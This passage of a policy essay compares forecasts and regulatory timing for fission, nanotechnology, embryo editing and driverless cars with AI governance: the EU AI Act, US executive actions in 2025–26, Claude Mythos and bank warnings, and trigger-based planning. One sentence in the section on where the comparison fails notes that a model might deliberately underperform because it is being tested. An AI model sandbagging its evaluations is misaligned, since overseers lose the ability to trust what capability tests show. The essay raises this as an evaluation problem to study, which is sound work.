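| Fission | A bomb was remote and perhaps too heavy to fly | Advisory Committee on Uranium | 1940 memorandum, then the MAUD report | 27 months from the memorandum to Army control |
| Nanotechnology | Self-replicating machines within decades | Scientific academies, then research funders | 2004 report on nearer risks | Over 15 years to EU data rules |
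| Embryo editing | No use until it was safe and widely accepted | Academies and summits | He's announcement in 2018 | 27 months to a specific crime in China |
| Driverless cars | Wide use around 2020 or 2021 | Legislatures, and state agencies such as California's DMV | Missed dates, then the 2026 freeway incidents | No federal law from the 2017 bills; six days in California |

The last column compares quite different things. The DMV used a power it already had, while China and the EU had to change their laws and Roosevelt had to create a military programme. The comparison is still useful because it separates the time needed to notice a problem from the time needed to get the power to deal with it.

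One way to judge the estimates is by what a correct date would have changed, which for fission was probably a lot. If Briggs's committee had understood in October 1939 what Frisch and Peierls worked out five months later, it would have struggled to justify a grant of only $6,000. Secrecy and a cautious chairman then added to the delay.

A correct date would have changed very little for nanotechnology. The academies identified the nearer danger in 2004 and the government accepted their view, but no institution had both the responsibility and the money. The long wait for European rules was also due to scientific difficulty, since regulators can't require a test that nobody has developed.

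Embryo editing is a mixed case. Scientists misjudged how soon somebody would try it, and a warning in 2016 might have persuaded China to criminalize it earlier. But He Jiankui hid his work from the authorities, and the people who knew about it had nowhere obvious to report it, so a summit of academies couldn't have stopped him even with a perfect forecast.

The wrong date for driverless cars did little damage to public policy. Disagreements over safety, lawsuits and state powers stopped the federal bills, and the missed deadlines only made it easier to leave them unfinished. Britain even benefited from starting too soon. But an estimate that is too early can do other damage. Investors in driverless cars lost money, and a government that had rewritten its road laws around Ford's promised car would have had to rewrite them again.

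These four cases were chosen because their expected dates were wrong, so they can't show how often official forecasts fail. They also differ in who wanted the technology and who stood to be hurt. California's six-day response depended on a law the state had passed 14 years earlier, before anyone knew when driverless taxis would arrive or that roadworks would be the problem.

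## Three AI policy cases in which the expected date moved quickly

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI as capable as a person at every mental task was at least decades away. In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036.

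The council also had a reason that didn't depend on the date. It thought the government's near- to medium-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Officials would fund research on more advanced AI and learn to handle extreme risks by dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

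The council's confidence about the date fits badly with its own footnotes. One cites a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Another gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. Half of the AI researchers in a survey the council cites thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. An official who took these figures seriously could not have ruled out the 2030s.

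The argument that the same policies would work in either case was better, but it could not hold forever. It held in 2016 because nobody could yet test or license a general AI, and hiring specialists would help however soon one came. But once a government has to decide whether a company may release a particular model, it needs to know whether the fears about that model are justified. The council asked a subcommittee to monitor milestones and report regularly to senior officials. Researchers suggested one milestone would be a model that, after learning to translate English into Spanish, could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Language models became able to do this in the early 2020s, after the administration that wanted the reports had left office.

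### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by intended use. It called for a ban on a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. The maker of an ordinary chatbot would only have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

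A system's category depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. That works for software that ranks job applications, but a language model has no single purpose, and its developer may sell the same model to a recruiter, a hospital and a novelist. The Commission could have added high-risk uses without a new law, but only within eight areas the proposal already listed, such as education and policing. It could not have used this power to regulate a model itself, however dangerous the model became.

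General-purpose models already existed at the time of the proposal. Ten months earlier, in June 2020, OpenAI had given selected developers access to GPT-3, which could write, translate and answer questions.

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, produced a draft that mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to exempt it. Selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and a company that adapted one for a high-risk use would take on the Act's duties. But a small firm that built a hiring tool on somebody else's model could not inspect the training data or fix the model's faults. In May 2022 France, which was chairing by then, proposed giving some of the duties to the model's developer.

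Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022. They kept the French idea but postponed the details, giving the Commission up to 18 months after the law came into force to decide how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. A developer could also avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Officials had already finished the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

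The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so it could respond. In June 2023 it voted for separate duties for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

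Negotiators agreed on a compromise on the EU's AI Act on 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, and developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test for dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages.

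| Duties | Start date in the Act | Commission's proposal of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The Commission wanted the later dates because the supporting work was behind schedule, not because it had changed its view of when the harm would come. European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and many governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies were already using biased hiring software when the Commission proposed the Act, but under the new dates the duties that cover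 it could start more than six and a half years after the proposal. The duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission had not planned in 2021, began on time.

The original problem was mostly that the drafters classified systems by their purpose. Even if they had known in April 2021 that ChatGPT would appear in 19 months, this approach would have led them to class it as a chatbot that has to identify itself as a machine. If they had written duties for models without a particular purpose, but expected no powerful ones before 2030, the duties would have been ready before the drafters expected to need them.

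The expected date probably also affected how seriously governments took a category they already knew about. Slovenia's draft exempted general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT, when the harm may have seemed remote, and Parliament wrote substantial duties for it within seven months of ChatGPT's release. But a year after the release, three of the EU's largest countries still opposed binding rules, largely out of concern for their own industries.

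The duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. If legislators had kept the Council's version and its 18-month delay, developers might have had until February 2026. The new category could also go out of date. Computing operations are fairly easy to count, but developers keep getting more ability from the same number of them, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. This time the Commission can change the threshold, or designate a particular model, without a new law.

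### American officials and imminent AGI

In the United States, several prominent forecasts shifted to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones again in 2026. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, disappointed many people who had hoped for a great leap. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, announced that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

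Sacks's full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was mainly about a "rapid take-off", in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind. He saw the opposite happening. Five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another, and the models were becoming more specialised. He called AGI "overhyped" but gave no date for it, and said the race was so dynamic that "this could change". Sriram Krishnan, another senior White House adviser on AI, was less careful. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

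Neither man had strong evidence about the date. Competition among five companies makes it less likely that one of them will control everything, but all five could reach AGI within a few months of one another. Krishnan based his conclusion largely on one product. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, pointed out that GPT-5 was not a significantly bigger model and that its score fitted METR's task-length trend exactly. The article predicted that the disappointment would make preparations for transformative AI seem less urgent, and warned that it could give people like Sacks a false sense of security.

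The forecasters then seemed to confirm the officials' view. When Kokotajlo moved his dates later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about imminent AGI, reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Marcus argued that the country had built its entire national policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around a fantasy.

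If so, national policy should have changed when the expected date changed. The table lists some of the main policy decisions alongside the expectations at the time.

| Period | Expectations | US policy |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei thinks AI smarter than almost all humans most likely in 2026 or 2027 | Trump revokes President Biden's order on safety testing |
| August 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan dismiss imminent AGI | Trump agrees to chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue |
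| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| April to June 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | Agreements to test models, then a framework for review before release |

The deregulation came months before GPT-5, while some prominent forecasts were still short. Biden's order had instructed companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and three days later signed another order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

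The later decisions also had earlier origins. Nvidia had announced in July that Washington would allow it to resume the chip sales. Selling advanced chips to a rival seems less dangerous if AGI is far away, so longer timelines could in principle have led to the deal, but Transformer mentions reports that White House technology staff never vetted the revenue-sharing plan. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the December order as concerning federal pre-emption of state AI laws, which House Republicans had already tried to enact in May. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove their ten-year ban on state AI rules.

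Officials therefore used the longer timelines mostly to justify policies they already wanted. They could have defended light regulation with a short timeline too, by arguing that America had to reach AGI before China. By January 2026, Sacks was citing the race with China and treating demands for more safety measures as abandoning it, Fortune (2026) reported.

A justification can still have effects. An agency head who wanted to prepare for rapid AI progress would have had a harder time after two White House advisers publicly dismissed the idea. This kind of influence is hard to detect because it mostly prevents work from starting.

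### The reversal of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. By 5 May the White House was considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That day the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then suggested that companies might have to prove future models safe before release "just like an FDA drug", in a television interview quoted by the campaign group Encode.

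It was doubtful whether the president had the power to require this. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that he couldn't make vetting compulsory, but that CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, already had the tools for a voluntary system. Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025.

The White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, attribute the cancellation to a few last-minute phone calls, although the draft order disclaimed any power to compel. One caller was Sacks, who had left his White House post, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Trump explained that the country was leading China and that the order "gets in the way".

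On 2 June he signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order rules out any compulsory licence. Under its voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

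Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted much more forcefully. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which led to their removal from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a chaotic ban on foreign users. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a wider launch.

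The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, calls this licensing in all but name. OpenAI publicly confirmed that the government had asked for the limited release, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the think tank's politics. It is harder to judge whether every developer faces the same treatment, because the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it.

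Shorter AGI timelines probably did not cause this reversal, although Kokotajlo and Lifland did bring their forecast dates forward in April. Trump's officials responded to something a model could already do. The June order deals with software flaws and cyberattacks and mentions neither AGI nor any forecast, and Hassett was also talking about models that create such vulnerabilities. The 2016 report had placed this danger among the government's current concerns, with the comment that AI would play a growing part in both attack and defence.

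Staff changes may have made the reversal easier. Sacks had left his White House role by mid-April, and Krishnan announced, without giving a reason, that he would leave at the end of June, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Sacks still had enough influence to help stop the May signing, so his departure can't fully explain the reversal.

Sacks continued to oppose new rules throughout this period. In October 2025 he called Anthropic's safety campaigning "regulatory capture" based on fearmongering. In August 2026 he dismissed its chief executive's proposals as a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks may sincerely believe all the reasons he gives for his position, but if his policy stays the same whether AGI looks close or distant, his estimate of the date probably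 doesn't determine it.

Within 66 days of the Mythos announcement, the US executive branch went from considering almost no control over releases to removing a model from public access. The EU took 32 months from the release of ChatGPT to introduce its first duties for general-purpose models. The US moved faster by leaving out much of what makes a law useful, including published standards and a clear way to challenge a decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that some action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to set rules for such cases, with disclosure and access to the courts.

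### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

Financial authorities moved even faster than the White House. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at the Treasury. The heads of Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase couldn't. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

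Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given about 40 to 50 organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The members included JPMorgan Chase, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's lead over other developers was short. By 5 May, four weeks after the announcement, Axios described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos's capabilities.

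The British response took longer but left more of a public trail.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos; US officials meet the bank chiefs |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets major banks and financial firms; the press has reported that the Bank of England plans a similar meeting |
| 15 April | Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, names Mythos in a speech |
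| 22 April | A group that the Bank of England convened declares the industry prepared |
| 15 May | The Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issue a joint warning |

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank would put Mythos on the agenda of its existing Cross Market Operational Resilience Group and the group's AI taskforce within two weeks. The group includes the chief executives of Britain's eight largest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers, along with the authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Bailey said in his speech that cyber risk had risen faster in regulators' rankings than any other category in recent years.

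On 22 April the group announced that the financial services industry was prepared for frontier AI and broader risks, as reported in Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group's members include the heads of the largest banks, so these banks were partly judging themselves.

The May statement, 23 days later, was less reassuring. The authorities rated frontier models above skilled humans and warned that the models also worked faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. The law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) concluded that firms that had spent too little on basic security would become increasingly exposed. The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, because an industry can have good plans and still contain badly protected firms. But a bank director who read only the first could easily have thought little was left to do.

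The American meeting has drawn a different criticism. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". The bank chiefs left with a serious warning but no indication of what they had to do about it.

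Shah describes three ways a warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair could matter after a successful attack. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings about a company's central risks. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose material cyber risks. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company whose security was unreasonable given what it knew. Without a record of the warning, the parties would have to argue about what the officials had said. No court has yet decided whether such a warning creates a duty for a company's board.

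He wants regulators to set out in advance when they would call such a meeting and which institutions would have to attend. Afterwards, regulators would send each institution a confidential summary, which its chief executive would pass to the board's risk committee. Officials may prefer to leave no record, since lawyers could later demand it and it might limit what regulators can do in the next case. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already working out their own versions of what the meeting required, and that regulators can't correct those versions without seeing them.

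His proposal seems worth the small amount of paperwork. It would not have delayed the meeting, because the summary comes afterwards, and banks that did not attend would have a better chance of learning what regulators expected.

The warning may have worked despite the lack of a record. Anthropic had consulted CISA and briefed senior officials before the announcement, so the government already had a working channel to the company. Wall Street banks were testing Mythos on their own systems by 13 April. Canada's central bank met its firms within three days and Britain's group met within 15, which suggests that established relationships were more useful than a new institution would have been. The Americans were also lucky that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

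The warning that supervisors received through these channels depended on a private company. If Anthropic had kept its test results secret, or had released the model without fully understanding its abilities, the supervisors would have learned of the danger later, perhaps from an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute did evaluate Mythos independently and, according to The Next Web, found it roughly comparable to other models on single tasks but better at combining steps into a complete intrusion.

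Some specialists doubted that the danger began in April. Bruce Schneier called the announcement a public relations exercise and said that the security firm Aisle had found some of the same flaws with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. He accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack. If he is right, part of the threat existed before regulators noticed it, and the announcement changed their estimate of the danger more than the danger itself. ENISA had included AI abuse in a list of threats in 2024, but no finance minister summoned bank chiefs in response.

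British supervisors could tell their banks to look for flaws faster, but many of those banks still had to do it without Mythos, the model that had prompted the warning. In mid-April Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to British financial institutions within a week. According to Jones Walker, the Trump administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April. CMS reported in May that only around 40 organisations, most of them American, had access after the White House asked that the model not be distributed more widely.

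## Sorting by observed warning signs instead of dates

Financial authorities called banks to a meeting about Mythos because of what the model could already do, not because a forecast had changed. But nobody had agreed beforehand which test result should lead to such a meeting, and a less prominent announcement might not have led to one. A *trigger* is an observation, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action whatever the forecast date. Astronomers and flood engineers have used triggers for years, and AI developers have adopted a version for dangerous capabilities.

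### Asteroid thresholds

Two international groups, both endorsed by the United Nations, share the work of responding to asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories with the specialists who calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) studies how spacecraft could prevent an impact. *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains the three thresholds that SMPAG agreed on in February 2017.

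| Action | Size of asteroid | Chance of impact | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 10 metres | Over 1% | No limit |
| Authorities start preparing on the ground | Over 20 metres | Over 10% | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Over 50 metres | Over 1% | Within 50 years |

Issuing a warning takes little effort, so a 1% chance of impact is enough. SMPAG calls this figure a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. Preparing on the ground requires a higher probability because emergency planners need to know roughly where the asteroid would land. Mission planning can begin much further ahead because a spacecraft may have to study the asteroid before another tries to deflect it. The 20-metre limit is fairly low because an object of about 18 metres did surprising damage around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk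 in 2013.

Two of the thresholds include a number of years, so they depend partly on time. But astronomers can usually name the day of a possible impact without knowing whether the asteroid will hit.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the system in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had reported it on 27 December 2024. A month later, IAWN issued a warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which gave a 1.3% chance of impact on that date. IAWN estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. At the upper end of that range, the blast could do damage up to 50 kilometres away. The table follows the case through SMPAG's statements and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

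| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its warning |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG meets and decides it is too early for immediate action |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG begins discussing activities but recommends no mission |
| 18 February | 3.1%, the peak | No new threshold crossed |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN keeps watching to confirm the fall |
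| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues the all-clear |

The probability rose and then collapsed because better observations narrowed the range of places the asteroid could pass. Suppose that it could pass anywhere along a line 80 Earth-widths long, with every position equally likely, and that the Earth lies on this line. The chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. The European Space Agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8%, and its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) described this rise and fall as an expected pattern.

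The thresholds kept people from overreacting. The probability more than doubled in 20 days, but officials did not have to argue about whether 3.1% was high enough to start preparing cities, because they had already set that threshold at 10%. IAWN also had a rule for standing down and would issue a new notice if the chance fell below 1%.

Even here, one trigger was ambiguous. The size estimate of 40 to 90 metres spanned SMPAG's 50-metre limit, and nobody could narrow it quickly. SMPAG met anyway, which was sensible because a meeting takes little effort. Warnings at a 1% probability will nearly always turn out to be false alarms, so the first response has to be small enough that little is lost if it proves unnecessary.

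The timing was also lucky. The asteroid was due to fade from view in April 2025 and return in June 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 5% when it faded, space agencies would have had to choose between building a spacecraft they probably wouldn't need and waiting until 2028 for new data, when only four and a half years would be left before the possible impact. A threshold can set when people start considering that choice, but not which option they should take.

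### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Flood engineers know that the sea is rising but not how fast, and their defences can take decades to build. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method for problems like this. Planners map several possible sequences of measures, called pathways, and try to keep open the option of switching between them, instead of choosing one plan for the most likely future.

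Each measure has a *tipping point*, the conditions beyond which it no longer achieves its aim. The measure's "sell-by date" is when conditions reach that point, which happens sooner if they change faster. Planners monitor indicators such as sea level and start the next measure when an indicator reaches its trigger value. They can work with rough dates. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it good enough to know that a tipping point will come in about 50 years, and between 40 and 60.

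The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London and the land downstream, applies this approach. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how its designers link a measurement to a decision:

1. They choose an indicator, such as sea level at Southend.
2. They find the threshold at which the existing defences would no longer be good enough.
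3. They choose a response and estimate its lead time, including planning and construction.
4. They use the indicator's rate of change to predict when it will reach the threshold, and count back by the lead time. The result is the *decision point*.
5. They move the decision point earlier in case the indicator rises faster than expected.

This is the start-date rule used for encryption, except that regular measurements keep correcting the arrival date. The trigger can also be a level of the sea, with no date attached:

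trigger level = threshold − (fastest plausible rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a wall is adequate until the sea rises another 30 centimetres, and that raising the wall takes 15 years. If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 9 centimetres during the work, so work has to start when the sea has risen 21 centimetres. If the rate could be as high as 10 millimetres a year, work should start at 15 centimetres. If the slower rate then turns out to be right, work will start in year 25, ten years earlier than necessary.

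The threshold can also be the number of times a flood barrier closes each year. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has to close more often as the sea rises, but it needs time between closures for maintenance. The 2008 paper assumed a limit of 70 closures a year, and the UK government now gives an average of 50. Once closures reach the limit, the response is to raise the defences upstream so that the gates can stay open during more high tides.

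The plan's first five-year review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found the estuary changing much as expected and kept the existing timings. The ten-year review led the agency to move several deadlines earlier, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Decision or work | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
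| Raise defences downstream | By 2040, with 5 years of planning | By 2040, with 10 to 15 years of planning |
| Choose what replaces or improves the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have that option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the measured rate of sea level rise matched the plan, so the 2070 date could stay, but that more frequent barrier closures meant the upstream work might have to come sooner. The other changes came from more realistic estimates of how long planning and approval take. The agency now allows 30 years between deciding what to do about the barrier and finishing the work, compared with 20 in the original plan. Planning and building the present barrier and its related defences also took about 30 years after the floods of 1953.

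An institution that watched only for changes in the danger would have missed these corrections. A flood planner, for example, can forecast sea level accurately and still build the defenses too late.

The Thames plan is also unusual. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers and found 18 that identified indicators to monitor and 13 that also set values to trigger action. Few places had fully carried out a pathway. Most planning rules assume a fixed plan, developers want to know what they will be allowed to build, and politicians face elections long before a trigger is likely to be reached. On the Hutt River in New Zealand, residents asked for land to be cleared for the river straight away, because the money was available and might not be later. Their concern was reasonable, since a trigger is of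 little use if there is no money left to act when it is reached.

### If-then commitments for AI

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The tiers in the EU code and OpenAI's "tracked" categories rely on such thresholds. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the general form of these commitments. If a model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing the model, or even developing it, until they are.

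One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get this help. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it in 30 years can accept the same commitment, because the sceptic thinks it will require nothing of the developer for a long time. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, a company that prefers conditional limits to an immediate halt, though his argument doesn't depend on that connection. The argument does assume that somebody will notice when a model gains the dangerous capability.

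Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) tried to allow for this in much the same way as the Thames engineers. The company said it would test its models each time their effective computing power, a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms, grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a sixfold increase was still safe. Because this margin was larger than the gap between tests, a model should not have been able to cross the threshold before the next test.

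For biology, Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, although it had not confirmed this. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached that threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November it judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold.

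Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with that last judgment but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable. Evaluators can't safely let people try to make a new biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes, such as difficult questions and harmless laboratory problems. These can show that today's model falls short in several ways, but they are much less informative about whether the next model will fix all of those weaknesses at once.

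Anthropic's decisions in 2025 and 2026 also show how much room a capability threshold leaves for judgment. In 2025 the company acted because it could not rule the danger out. That is a low bar for acting, and probably the right one for a mass-casualty weapon. But whether a company can rule out a danger depends on how hard it looks, how good its tests are and how much doubt it will tolerate. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary risk management settles what counts as acceptable risk at the planning stage. They find that safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established methods, and that the science changes too quickly for a stable consensus.

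### Where the comparison fails

Asteroids are an unusually easy case because outsiders do the measuring. Three centres used observations from telescopes around the world to calculate the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and none of them stood to lose money by reporting a high one. But AI developers run most of the tests on their own models and would bear the cost of stricter safeguards. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models, and METR has looked inside Anthropic, but they depend largely on access that the companies agree to give.

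More observation also makes an asteroid's orbit more certain. For AI, measurement can get worse as the danger approaches, because the strongest models score near the top of the existing tests. A model might also underperform because it is being tested.

Another difficulty is that AI capabilities can jump between tests. The sea rises by millimetres a year, so a planner who misses one reading loses little. But a new AI model can be much more capable than the last, and users may find new ways to get more from a model after its developer has finished testing it. More frequent tests help track gradual improvement, but they can't warn of an ability that appears all at once.

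The largest problem is lead time. The Thames formula subtracts a fixed amount for each year of preparation. When an ability keeps doubling, the planner must instead divide by two for each doubling that fits into the lead time. Suppose a danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026.

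| Protection | Lead time | Doublings in that time | Task length at which work must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's order | 4 months | 1 | 80 hours |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, once passed | 18 months | 4.5 | About 7 hours |
| A new law, from first draft to enforcement | 5 years | 15 | About 18 seconds |

The 160-hour figure is invented and the doubling time could change, but the last row would look absurd under almost any similar assumptions. No legislature would begin work on a law because a computer could do 18 seconds' worth of a programmer's job, and reaching a trigger set that low would not be evidence of the danger. An institution that waits for a warning sign will therefore be late if its protection takes five years to put in place and the ability it guards against doubles three times a year.

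A trigger can therefore replace a forecast only where the response is quick. For slower responses, most of the work has to be done before the trigger. A parliament could pass a law whose powers take effect only when a model reaches a stated level, leaving just the last few weeks of work until then. The American order of June 2026 does this in a modest way, using a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models its voluntary framework covers.

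Such a law would need a precise trigger. American agencies may write adaptive plans for managing water, but Haasnoot and colleagues report that courts have rejected some for being too vague about how they would meet the agencies' legal duties. A statute that took effect when AI became "dangerously capable" would probably have the same problem. One tied to a particular test would be easier to defend in court, but the test could be out of date within a year.

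People must also be ready to respond when a trigger is met. NASA (2025) attributes the handling of 2024 YR4 to decades of progress in observing technology and to increasingly mature institutions. IAWN knew whom to notify, SMPAG already had a meeting planned, and the UN had an office to pass the warning to governments. Some sectors have similar arrangements for AI, such as the one British regulators used to contact the banks, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model that crosses a threshold in several countries at once.

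### Measures for any timeline

Governments can avoid part of the problem by choosing measures that are worth taking no matter when AI becomes dangerous. Patching software faster, practicing work without computers, hiring people who can test AI, and protecting employees who report dangers would be useful in either 2027 or 2040. An institution that takes three years to change direction is better off with these measures than with a plan it has to rewrite whenever a forecaster changes a date.

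Measures that suit every timeline are easy to agree on, which can make them look more sufficient than they are, as they did in the White House's 2016 report. They also tend to be moderate. Stopping a model's development could be essential if the danger is a few months away and a serious mistake if it is 30 years away, so institutions that take sensible precautions still have to judge which is more likely.

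### A spread of effort

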